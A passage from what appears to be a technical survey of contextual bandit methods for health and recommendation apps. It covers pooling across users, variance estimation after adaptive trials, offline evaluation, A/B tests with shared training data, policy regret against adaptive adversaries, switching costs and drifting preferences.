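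Huch, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *RoME*, relax that requirement. Their algorithm models only the extra effect of a suggestion over sending nothing, and it leaves the rest to a flexible baseline that need not be correct (this builds on action-centring, which belongs with the methods for drifting baselines). The effect of a suggestion $a$ on user $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\langle\, \theta^{\text{shared}} + \theta^{\text{user}}_i + \theta^{\text{time}}_t,\; z(x,a) \,\rangle .$$

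Here $t$ is measured from the day the user joined, so the time term can represent a typical decline like the one HeartSteps found. To stop the many personal parameters from fitting noise, the algorithm penalises large values. It also penalises differences between users whom the designer considers similar, and between adjacent points in time. It then chooses actions by Thompson sampling, keeping the probability of silence away from zero and one.

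Huch and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ up to logarithms after $K$ stages of recruitment, where one new user joins per stage and $d$ is the number of features in $z$. A complicated baseline does not make the bound worse. However, the number of personal parameters grows with every recruit, and the proof assumes that they add no more than a logarithmic amount, so the theorem partly assumes that learning about each new person adds little regret. The researchers acknowledge that their technical assumptions may be implausible when there is more than one kind of suggestion.

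The simulations covered three settings, with 50 runs of 200 stages in each. When all users responded alike, RoME and IntelligentPooling performed about equally well. RoME had clearly lower regret when users differed, and also when the baseline was nonlinear and effects changed over time. In this last setting, the hardest, it beat each competitor in at least 48 of the 50 runs. The network of similar users was known in the simulations, but a real app would have to guess it from something like a shared school or workplace.

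Huch and colleagues also used the records of 108 participants in the Valentine study, a trial of activity notifications for people in cardiac rehabilitation, to estimate how RoME would have performed. They estimated that it would have raised step counts by 3.5%, or about 140 steps a day, over the constant randomisation that the trial used. They report p-values of at most 0.01 against every competing algorithm, but the i.i.d. resampling may make these misleading. If the paired tests compare the 100 bootstrap samples behind the estimates, drawing more samples would make almost any difference look significant. In a similar analysis of a study of medical interns, the older action-centred bandit did about as well as RoME.

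### How pooling makes people dependent on each other

When users share a model, one person's response changes what another person receives. Ana's low scores for walks on Monday make the app less likely to suggest a walk to Ben on Tuesday. The same happens in Oralytics, a toothbrushing app that pools its users' data.

This complicates the analysis after a trial. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes practice as a cycle of deploying an algorithm, analysing its data and redesigning it for the next deployment. Exploration can burden people or make them abandon the app, so researchers have to learn as much as they can from each round of data.

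Zhang and colleagues assume that each person has a set of potential outcomes, one for every sequence of actions the app could send, and that these sets are drawn independently from one population. Within a set, the outcomes can depend on each other and on past actions in any way, which allows for moods, drift and habituation. But each person's observed history contains only the outcomes for the actions the algorithm chose, and the algorithm chose them using everyone's earlier data, so different people's observed histories are dependent.

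Suppose the app sets its sending rate from the first two weeks of data. If the forty users happen to respond well in those weeks, the app sends them all more suggestions. By week six they are all more tired of the suggestions than they would otherwise have been, so the estimated average effect is low for all forty at once. If the trial were repeated with forty other people, the opposite might happen.

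The sandwich estimator, the usual variance estimator for repeated measurements, cannot detect an error that all forty people share. Each person contributes a term $\psi_i$ to the equation that determines the final estimate (in a regression, the sum of that person's residuals, each multiplied by its predictors). The estimator uses the spread of $\psi_i$ across people, so it accounts for correlation within a person without needing a value for $\rho$, but a shared error does not increase that spread.

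The adaptive sandwich estimator of Zhang and colleagues replaces $\psi_i$ with

$$\psi_i + \dot\Psi \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} M_t\, \phi_{t,i}.$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of decision times per person, and $\phi_{t,i}$ is person $i$'s contribution to the estimate that determines the app's policy after time $t$. The matrix $M_t$ describes how far an error in that policy shifts the final result, and $\dot\Psi$ (the derivative of the average $\psi$ with respect to the quantity of interest) converts the shift to the scale of $\psi$. The formula now also includes the uncertainty that arises when a person's early responses push the whole app towards sending more.

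If the analyst's model is exactly right, every $M_t$ is zero and the two estimators agree in large samples. In the example, the model would have to include recent suggestions and get the shape of their effect right. The sending rate would then change which data the app collects, but not the quantity the analyst estimates.

Zhang and colleagues tested both estimators on simulated trials with 50 decisions per person. The reward depended on recent exposure, much like the HeartSteps dosage variable, but neither the algorithm nor the analyst modelled this dependence. A "steepness" setting controlled how strongly the probability of treatment, which was kept between 0.1 and 0.9, changed with the estimated effect. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value over 2,000 simulated trials.

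| Effect of exposure | Steepness | People | Standard sandwich | Adaptive sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 75.8% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 86.7% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 500 | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 54.9% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 45.9% | 95.3% |

Coverage of 45.9% implies that the true standard error was about 3.2 times the reported one, if the errors were roughly normal and centred on zero. Recruiting more people did not improve the standard estimator's coverage, because the shared error and the ordinary sampling error shrink at the same rate. The standard estimator was nearly adequate when the algorithm was gentle and the effect of exposure was small.

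The correction requires the probability of every action to stay above some fixed minimum and to change smoothly with the data. UCB fails both conditions because it always takes the action with the highest total. The theory also assumes many people relative to the complexity of the problem, and the 90.9% in the table suggests that fifty can be too few when the algorithm reacts strongly.

### Newer methods and what they assume about people

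More recent work shows that the usual variance estimate, with data grouped by patient, sometimes needs no correction. Ganesaraman and Kosorok (2026), in *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data*, study an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each policy in an MDP and updates its choice of policy after each batch of decisions. They prove that errors in the earlier policies do not affect the final variance in large samples if value is an exactly linear function of known features. In simulations with 25 to 250 patients, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 92% to 96% of runs.

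They also prove that the algorithm can find the best policy with a fixed number of patients, however small, if it follows them long enough and they keep visiting a wide enough range of states. In simulations with only two patients, the median shortfall after 246 decisions was about 1% of the benchmark value. This seems to contradict the design effect, under which 20 people were never worth more than 67 ratings.

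The difference comes from the two models' assumptions. Ganesaraman and Kosorok assume that all patients in the same state respond to treatment in the same way throughout the study. Then a long record of two patients can be enough to learn how everyone responds. This assumption rules out someone like Ana, unless the state includes her harshness, and any drift that the state does not capture. I don't expect it to hold for a rating scale, though it may be closer to the truth for a well-measured physiological response.

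### Offline evaluation with repeated raters

Designers often want to test a new bandit on old records before letting it near users. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, propose a method called replay for records in which the old system chose actions uniformly at random. It works as follows:

1. Show the new algorithm the context of the next logged event.
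2. If it picks the action that the old system took, reveal the reward and let the algorithm learn from it.
3. Otherwise discard the event, and move on without changing the algorithm.

With $K$ actions, the method keeps one event in $K$ on average. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that if the logged events are i.i.d., the history the algorithm receives has the same distribution as it would in live use. The i.i.d. assumption is a reasonable approximation for a news page with mostly unrelated visitors, but it fails for an app with forty returning users.

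Discarding events also leaves fewer ratings from each person, so a replayed learner will tend to learn about the average user faster than a live one could. Suppose the app will go live with 20 people who give 50 ratings each. With three actions, replay needs about 3,000 logged ratings to give the learner 1,000. If each logged person also gave 50, these come from 60 people, and the learner sees only about 17 ratings from each. With $\rho = 0.3$, its 1,000 ratings are then worth roughly 170 independent ones, compared with 64 in live use. Replay also keeps fewer of the ratings given during a mood that lasts for several messages, which makes the learner's task easier still.

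Importance weighting keeps all the records and reweights them instead. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, give the common clipped form, which for rewards is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_s \mid x_s)}{\max\{\pi_0(a_s \mid x_s),\, c\}}\; r_s .$$

The old policy is $\pi_0$, the candidate is $\pi$, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents enormous weights but adds some bias. Setting $c$ to zero gives the plain estimator. If rewards depend only on the present context and action, repeated raters add noise to the plain estimator but do not bias it as an estimate for the people in the log. For example, if the candidate always suggests a walk and the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random from three, each walk gets a weight of three and every other action gets zero. If Ana received 20 walks among her 50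 messages, her harshness is multiplied by 1.2 in the estimate, and if she received 14, it is multiplied by 0.84.

Sakhi and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Using a different constant for each person, estimated from that person's other ratings, would remove most of the noise from lasting offsets. The confidence interval should still treat the person as the unit, for example by resampling people rather than individual ratings. Sakhi and colleagues use confidence bounds to guarantee that a new policy will beat the old one, but they treat logged interactions as independent, so repeated ratings from the same people could make it too easy to approve a change.

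Logs from an earlier bandit are also harder to analyze because that bandit's probabilities changed as it learned. When it had nearly stopped trying an action, the few remaining tries get very large weights, which can make a plain average too erratic for ordinary confidence intervals. Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023), in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, give less weight to people whose data are noisier for this reason. In their simulations, intervals without this adjustment were either too narrow or needlessly wide, while adjusted intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

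Unlike the adaptive sandwich estimator, this approach allows exploration to fade, but it works best when each person has only a few decisions. For one broad class of models, the error in the normal approximation shrinks like $n^{-\gamma(1-L\alpha)/10}$, where $L$ is the number of decisions per person, $\alpha$ is the rate at which exploration fades, and $\gamma$ reflects how quickly people complete their sequences. The exponent is useful only if $\alpha$ is below $1/L$. In the forty-user app, with 450 decisions per person, $\alpha$ would have to be below $1/450$, so exploration could barely fade.

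### A/B tests in which both versions share data

A live experiment avoids the problems of old records. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the average outcomes. The comparison is valid if one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. This condition fails when both versions learn from the pooled data.

A test could assign half of the forty users to a greedy learner, which always sends whatever has the best average so far, and the other half to UCB. The UCB learner sends some disappointing stretches to find out how good they are, so its users get worse suggestions. The greedy learner gets the same information without having to send those stretches to its own users. It may well win the test, then get stuck on a poor message once it serves everyone and no other learner is exploring.

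*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) showed this with five bandit algorithms choosing among 11 items over two million rounds. With shared data, the greedy methods and UCB had much less regret than Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. When each algorithm learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling did best and epsilon-greedy rose from last place to second.

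Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when the test picks the wrong winner. When a greedy learner runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it shares data with UCB or epsilon-greedy, its regret stays below a constant, so it appears to beat an algorithm that is far better. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing does not change the winner. The risk of picking the wrong winner is therefore greatest when a company tests a version that explores less than the current one.

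The leakage also occurs in practice. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call it symbiosis bias and report evidence of it from a test on a global recommender system. According to Li, Wang and Wang, one version recommended more recently published content, and users of the unchanged version also began to consume more of it. The experiment assigned each country as a whole to one version, so this change is unlikely to have come from friends passing on recommendations.

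Li, Wang and Wang propose using the gradual roll-outs companies already do to check whether a comparison between two versions is misleading. It probably is if the new version looks better at every stage but the average outcome over all users gets worse as that version's share of traffic grows. This check can mislead when the same users return. In HeartSteps, the response to suggestions fell over six weeks, so a roll-out over the same period would show a declining average whichever version was better. Running several traffic splits simultaneously in separate groups that do not share data would avoid this problem.

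The obvious fix is to train each version only on its own users' data. When the same people give repeated ratings, this leaves each version with too few people to learn from. Splitting forty users gives each version twenty, and no amount of extra feedback from those twenty makup for the loss of the others. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data and weighting each record by the estimated probability that it came from one version or the other.

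*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the shared records for an advertising system that bids for the chance to show an advert. The new model trains on a record from the old one only if the new model would have ranked the same advert near the top and would not have bid much less. In a live deployment, filtered versions produced results closer to those of an interference-free reference model than either full sharing or full separation did. The best thresholds depended on the setting, so a company would have to search for them again in each new system.

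Even with complete separation, small groups have a problem because all twenty users of one version share a single learner, so an unlucky first week affects them all. Treating the twenty people in each group as independent then overstates the evidence, since each algorithm has gone through the learning process only once. Jeunen repeated the whole simulation 20 times to average out such luck. A trial could do something similar by splitting each version's users into several groups with separate learners, but each learner would then have even fewer people to learn from.

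## Measuring performance when past actions change later rewards

Correlated ratings make an action's expected reward harder to estimate. If people also react to what the learner showed them earlier, the expected reward itself depends on those earlier actions. Comparing the learner's action with another then requires an assumption about the past. Standard regret uses the learner's own past, even though choosing the other action earlier would have produced a different one.

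### Two definitions of regret

Let $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Theorists call whatever determines these rewards the adversary, and they call it adaptive if the rewards depend on earlier actions. A reader who enjoys a comic strip less after seeing it too often is an adaptive adversary in this sense, even without any malice. The simplest version of the problem leaves out contexts and compares the learner with a single action $y$ repeated in every round.

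Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give two ways to make that comparison. They work with losses, but in terms of rewards the definitions are:

| Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| $\max_y\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ r_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, y) - r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t) \big]$ | $\max_y\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y, \dots, y) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ |

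For each round, standard regret replaces only that round's action with a fixed action $y$ and keeps the learner's earlier choices. Policy regret puts $y$ in every round, so it compares the learner's total reward with what the learner would have earned by choosing $y$ from the start. The two are equal when rewards depend only on the current action.

Standard regret compares a learner's rewards with those another sequence of actions would have earned if the environment had still reacted to the learner's actual actions. When rewards depend on earlier actions, that comparison describes a situation that could never happen. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can then reduce its regret by making the alternatives score badly. Suppose one message annoys people so much that they give the next message a zero, whatever it is. A learner that sends this message every time earns nothing after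 the first round, but its standard regret is almost zero because any other message would also have scored zero.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz, Marinov and Mohri, 2018) shows that in some cases, any sequence of actions that does well on one of the two measures does badly on the other. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in that round, but both players get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), the reward per round is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection.

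Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. Under standard regret, every cooperative move is a mistake, because defecting would have earned more against the opponent's move in that round. A learner can keep standard regret low only by defecting almost every time, which earns about 0.2 a round. Low policy regret requires earning about 0.6 a round, which is what constant cooperation would have earned.

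Several papers prove regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ against "adaptive" adversaries. These bounds are correct, but they concern standard regret, and Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that readers can easily misunderstand them.

### A two-item example

For example, an app might show one of two items in each round. Item A is a favourite comic strip that quickly gets tiresome. Its reward is 1 if the app showed B in the previous round and 0.4 if the app showed A. The reward for item B is always 0.5.

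Suppose the learner shows A with probability $p$, independently in each round. The previous item was then A with probability $p$, so showing A earns an average of

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p \times 0.4 = 1 - 0.6p.$$

The learner shows A a share $p$ of the time and B otherwise, so its average reward is

$$p(1-0.6p) + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - 0.6p^2 .$$

If the learner uses both items, it has no standard regret only when both have the same average reward in its own history. That requires $1 - 0.6p = 0.5$, so $p = 5/6$, and the learner also averages 0.5. A learner that gradually shifts towards whichever item has given higher rewards will end up near this mixture, because A looks better than B when $p$ is below 5/6 and worse when $p$ is above it.

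The average reward is highest where its derivative, $0.5 - 1.2p$, is zero. This gives $p = 5/12$, or about 42%, and an average reward of 0.604. Strictly alternating between A and B gives rewards of 1 and 0.5 in turn, for a higher average of 0.75. No other sequence can do better in the long run, because every A that gives 1 must follow a B that gives 0.5, and repeating A gives only 0.4.

The table shows both kinds of regret per round, measured against the better of the two constant choices. A negative number means the learner beat the benchmark.

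| How the learner chooses | Average reward | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| At random, A five times in six | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, A 42% of the time | 0.604 | 0.146 | −0.104 |
| Alternating | 0.750 | −0.050 | −0.250 |

Always showing B has the highest standard regret in the table, but it earns as much as the random mixture with zero standard regret. The 42% mixture earns more than either, but its standard regret is 0.146 because A would have averaged 0.75 on the same history. A designer who showed A more often to lower that regret would reduce the reward.

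Policy regret ranks the five methods correctly, but it sets a low target. The benchmark is the better constant choice, B, so always showing B would match it. The 5/6 mixture would also meet it. Including every fixed probability of showing A in the comparison would raise the target to 0.604, and including rules that take the last item into account would raise it to 0.75.

Suppose people walk more when they get a walking suggestion every third day than when they get one every day. Policy regret includes the steps lost by sending daily suggestions only if the designer includes the every-third-day schedule in the comparison.

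In the two-item example, the designer could avoid the problem by adding the last item shown to the context. An ordinary contextual bandit would then learn to alternate between A and B. But this works only because B gives a slightly higher reward than a repeated A. If a repeated A gave 0.55, the bandit would learn to keep showing A. It would then average 0.55 with no standard regret, although alternation would still average 0.75.

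### Why no learner can handle unlimited memory

Policy regret is a more meaningful measure, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards.

Take any learner with $K$ possible actions. Let $y$ be the action it is most likely to choose first, and let $p$ be the probability that it does, so $p \ge 1/K$. In the first round, every action gives a reward of 1. From the second round on, every action gives a reward of 0 if the first action was $y$, and 1 otherwise.

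1. With probability $p$, the learner starts with $y$ and earns nothing in the remaining $T-1$ rounds. Its expected total is therefore $T - p(T-1)$.
2. Choosing any other action in every round would have earned $T$.
3. The policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which is at least $(T-1)/K$.

This grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching about 6,000 with three messages and 18,000 rounds. The learner's standard regret is zero because its latest action never affects the reward.

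A user who mutes an app for good after one irritating message behaves much like this environment. The learner can't tell in advance which message will make the user do this, and it can't reverse the effect later. The proof uses a worst-case environment for each learner, so learning may still be possible with some people who have long memories. But any guarantee on policy regret needs some assumption about how the influence of past actions fades.

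### Bounded memory and mini-batching

The usual assumption is that rewards depend only on the present action and the previous $m$. Such an environment is called $m$-memory-bounded, and the two-item example has $m = 1$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to this setting by a method called mini-batching:

1. Divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds each, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
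2. At the start of each batch, let the algorithm choose an action, and repeat that action until the batch ends.
3. Give the algorithm the average reward from the batch, as if the whole batch had been a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the recent history contains only the repeated action. The reward is then exactly what the learner would have received if it had used that action from the start. The first $m$ rounds still reflect the previous batch, but with rewards between 0 and 1 they can distort the comparison by at most $m$ in total. If the original algorithm has standard regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

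$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau .$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by $\tau$ because each mistake lasts a whole batch. The second covers the distorted rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end.

Suppose $R(J)$ is of order $J^q$. The first term is then $\tau^{1-q}T^q$, which grows with the batch length $\tau$, while the second term shrinks. If we ignore $m$ and other constants, the two terms are equal when $\tau = T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$, which gives a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

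For an algorithm with the usual $\sqrt{T}$ regret, $q$ is 1/2, so batches should have length $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds, each batch lasts about 22 rounds and the bound rises from 100 to about 464. The average regret per round also falls more slowly, so reducing it to 0.01 would take a million rounds instead of 10,000.

The constants make the guarantee much weaker. Arora, Dekel and Tewari apply the method to Exp3, which chooses at random but favours actions that have earned more. With two actions, $m = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, their formula gives batches of about ten rounds and bounds policy regret at about 2,000, or 0.2 a round. In the two-item example, this guarantees an average reward of only 0.3, less than the learner would get by always showing A.

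Mini-batching is most useful when an action takes time to produce its full reward. Suppose a serial comic strip earns a reward of 0.8 when the last three items a reader saw were all episodes of it, and 0.2 otherwise. If a learner shows the serial at random half the time, the last three items will all be episodes one time in eight, so the serial's average reward will be 0.275. It will look worse than another strip that always earns 0.5. Over a batch of 22 consecutive episodes, the serial averages about 0.72, so a batched learner can discover that it is better.

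When users return, the designer has to count rounds separately for each person. A pooled batch of 22 rounds in the forty-user app would end before most people had received a second message, so it would do almost nothing to remove the effects of their earlier messages.

The memory may also be long. In the HeartSteps dosage variable, a suggestion takes 90 decision points, or 18 days, to lose 99% of its weight. If the designer uses 90 decision points as the memory length, a person with 450 decision points can have at most four full batches.

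A designer who knows $m$ can discard the first $m$ rewards of each batch and choose a better batch length, of order $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$. For linear bandits, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that the bound then grows with the cube root of $m$ instead of in proportion to $m$. With $m = 90$ and $T = 450$, the formula gives batches of about 154 decision points, or a month. An app with three options would need all ninety days to try each option for one batch.

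### Switching costs and the slower rate

Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether a better algorithm could avoid the slower rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. They considered an environment that adds a fixed loss of 1 whenever the learner changes its action. This added loss depends only on the present action and the one before it, so the setting is a special case of memory with $m = 1$.

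The argument is easiest to follow in a simpler version by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir. Suppose a person's mood drifts at random from round to round and affects the scores of two messages equally. One message is always better by a small amount, $T^{-1/3}$. While the learner keeps sending one message, it can't tell whether a high score reflects a good mood or a good message. Switching messages provides evidence about which is better, because the mood changes by only one step between the two scores.

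That one step is still much larger than the difference of about $T^{-1/3}$ between the messages, so the learner needs about $1/(T^{-1/3})^2 = T^{2/3}$ changes to detect the difference, and it loses about $T^{2/3}$ in total by making them. If it makes far fewer changes, it can't identify the better message and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the difference is about 0.046 and detecting it takes roughly 464 changes.

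An ordinary random walk could drift about 100 points over 10,000 rounds, far outside any rating scale. Dekel, Ding and colleagues solved this with a "multi-scale random walk", in which the value in round $t$ is one random step away from the value in an earlier round. To find that earlier round, they subtract from $t$ the largest power of two that divides it. Round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on round 160, then 128, then the start, so its value is the sum of four steps instead of 180. Over 10,000 rounds, no value requires more than 14 steps, so the scores can stay between 0 and 1. Each change of action still reveals little about which action is better.

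The result is about how quickly regret must grow, and we can learn little from it about a study of ordinary length. For a deterministic learner, the proof gives a lower bound of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$, which is only 0.44 units of reward with two actions and 10,000 rounds.

The table gives the slowest achievable growth of policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. It combines these results with those in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018).

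| What the reward depends on | Learner sees only its own reward | Learner sees every action's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The present action | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| The present action, with a cost for switching | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| The present action and the last $m$, in any way | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| The entire history | $T$ | $T$ |

Seeing every action's reward lets the learner compare actions without switching between them. This solves the problem of switching costs, but not the general problem of past actions changing later rewards. Feng and Loh construct rewards that depend on the previous action, so the learner sees what each action would earn next after the actions it has taken, but never what that action would earn after a different sequence.

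*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) works out which kinds of feedback between these extremes preserve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate despite switching costs. For every pair of actions, choosing at least one of the two must reveal the rewards of both. A third action that reveals every reward isn't enough. An app could try to provide such feedback by asking people to score a message they didn't receive, but a guess about how they would have responded to a walking suggestion is a poor substitute for a step count.

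The shared mood is essential to the lower bound. When rewards are i.i.d., Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir achieve regret very close to $\sqrt{T}$ with on the order of $\log\log T$ changes. Returning raters have moods that last from one rating to the next, so the difficult case is relevant to them. It is less clear that they dislike change. Dekel, Ding and colleagues give the example of a website that annoys visitors by changing its content too often, but in the comics experiment ratings were slightly higher when the series changed every time.

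Two recent papers improve on simple mini-batching in different ways. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the best possible regret with switching costs is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}$$

when there are many more rounds than actions. Repeating one action through each batch cannot achieve this rate. Gan's algorithm changes actions up to four times at random moments within a batch and gives more weight to rewards near a planned change. This makes sense if moods drift, since scores just before and just after a change reflect nearly the same mood. The improvement is only logarithmic, however, and the proven upper bound has a constant of 310. With two actions, it guarantees nothing until there are roughly 400,000 rounds.

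*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) recovers regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ by assuming more about the environment. The opponent must react in the same way over time, and its reactions must depend only on the learner's last $m$ policies and change little when those policies change little. The learner chooses the best policy under the most favourable model that fits its data. It keeps that policy until a scheduled review or until the data contradict the model. The opponent's memory then adds only a term of order $m \log T$ to the regret, where $T$ counts episodes of fixed length.

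For boredom, these assumptions seem more reasonable than assuming an adversary that can change rewards arbitrarily. A person who tires of repeated suggestions this week will probably tire of them next week too. The comparison policies can also react to earlier events in an episode, so they could include one that alternates between items. But the learner needs a family of models that includes the true one, and people's reactions may change over a long study.

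### Repetition and the choice of benchmark

The practical objection to mini-batching is that each repetition of an item is another exposure to it. If people become satiated as *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models, a batch measures how much they enjoy an item after having too much of it.

In the two-item example, a 22-round batch of A that follows a batch of B gives a reward of 1 in the first round and 0.4 in each of the remaining 21, an average of 0.43. The learner will therefore rate B higher and settle on it. Discarding the first reward of each batch lowers A's average further, to 0.4, because that is the only round in which A gives 1. The method finds the best constant choice, but the app averages 0.5 a round when it could average 0.75.

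The block order in the comics experiment was a similar design, and it came last for both ratings and satisfaction. If repetition also makes people leave the app, the harm from a long batch continues after it ends, which violates the assumption of bounded memory.

A shorter batch reduces the exposure, but the previous batch then affects more of each measurement. Choosing the benchmark is a more basic problem. In *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021) assume that people like some novelty and may quickly get bored with an unchanging policy. They therefore measure regret against the best sequence of actions, in which the action can change from round to round. Finding that sequence is NP-hard in their model, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They use an approximation so that their algorithm can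 learn.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend mini-batching to benchmarks that change action up to $s$ times, which adds about $s\tau$ to the regret bound, where $\tau$ is the batch size. This is reasonable for a preference that changes twice a year. The bound is useless for a benchmark that switches actions every round, because over 10,000 rounds with batches of 22, the extra term would be about 220,000.

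A simple alternative is to treat a short pattern as one action. If "A then B" is an option, a batch that repeats it earns 0.75 a round, and the learner can discover that this beats repeating either item. The drawback is that there can be many patterns. Five comic series give 3,125 patterns of length five, so a bound that grows as $K^{1/3}$ would be about 8.5 times larger than for the five series alone. A designer could instead test a few sensible patterns, such as rotation, a favourite series every other time, and a rest after each repeat.

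Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues allow much richer benchmarks, which can respond to past events and change over time. They prove that a learner can't guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero unless the benchmark changes slowly and neither the benchmark nor the opponent has perfect memory. One of their algorithms has a regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of past rounds it stores. With three messages, for example, there are 59,049 possible sequences of the last ten. In a tallying bandit, a message's reward depends only on how many of the last few rounds used it, so ten rounds would give only 11 possible counts for each message.

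## Preferences that drift on their own: forgetting, restarting and cancelling the baseline

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as the arrival of winter, a new job or a knee injury. This drift is easier to handle than change caused by the learner, because the learner's choices do not affect the preferences it is tracking. But old feedback gradually becomes misleading, and a learner that discards it has less data to learn from.

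### Dynamic regret

If the best message in June is a poor one in December, matching the best fixed policy is not much of an achievement. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for each round:

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, \mu_t(\pi_t^*(x_t) \mid x_t) - \mu_t(a_t \mid x_t) \,\big].$$

Here $\mu_t(a \mid x)$ is the expected reward in round $t$, and $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy under that round's rewards.

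No learner can keep dynamic regret low if rewards can change completely in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much the rewards change. *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measures this in two ways. $S$ is the number of periods within which nothing changes. $\Delta$, the total variation, is the sum of the largest changes in any policy's expected reward from each round to the next.

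Suppose the expected reward of a walking suggestion, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by 0.3 when the school holidays begin and recovers when they end. Then $S$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 0.6. If the same fall and recovery happen gradually, $\Delta$ is still 0.6, but $S$ can be as large as the number of rounds.

If we ignore logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in terms of the first measure and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in terms of the second. In the forty-user app, with 18,000 rounds, that is about 230 for the sudden changes and 580 for the gradual ones, compared with 134 if nothing changes.

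The second rate follows from a rough calculation. If the learner relies on the last $w$ rounds, noise leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{w}$, and rewards drift by about $w\Delta/T$ over those rounds. The two errors are equal when $w = (T/\Delta)^{2/3}$. The learner then loses about $(\Delta/T)^{1/3}$ of reward per round, or $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in total. With $\Delta = 0.6$, the best window is about 970 rounds, or five days of the app.

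### Windows, discounts, restarts and change detection

Several methods make a linear bandit forget old data. They all keep the model $r_t = \langle \theta_t, z_t \rangle + \eta_t$, with weights $\theta_t$ that may now differ in every round, and change only how LinUCB uses past data.

A sliding window fits the weights to the last $w$ rounds. The learner adds each new round's terms to the matrix $V$ and to the running sum of rewards times features, then subtracts the terms of the round that just left the window. It therefore has to store every round in the window.

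Discounting lets old rounds fade instead. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, propose D-LinUCB, which gives a reward from $k$ rounds ago the weight $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ just below one. After each round it makes these updates:

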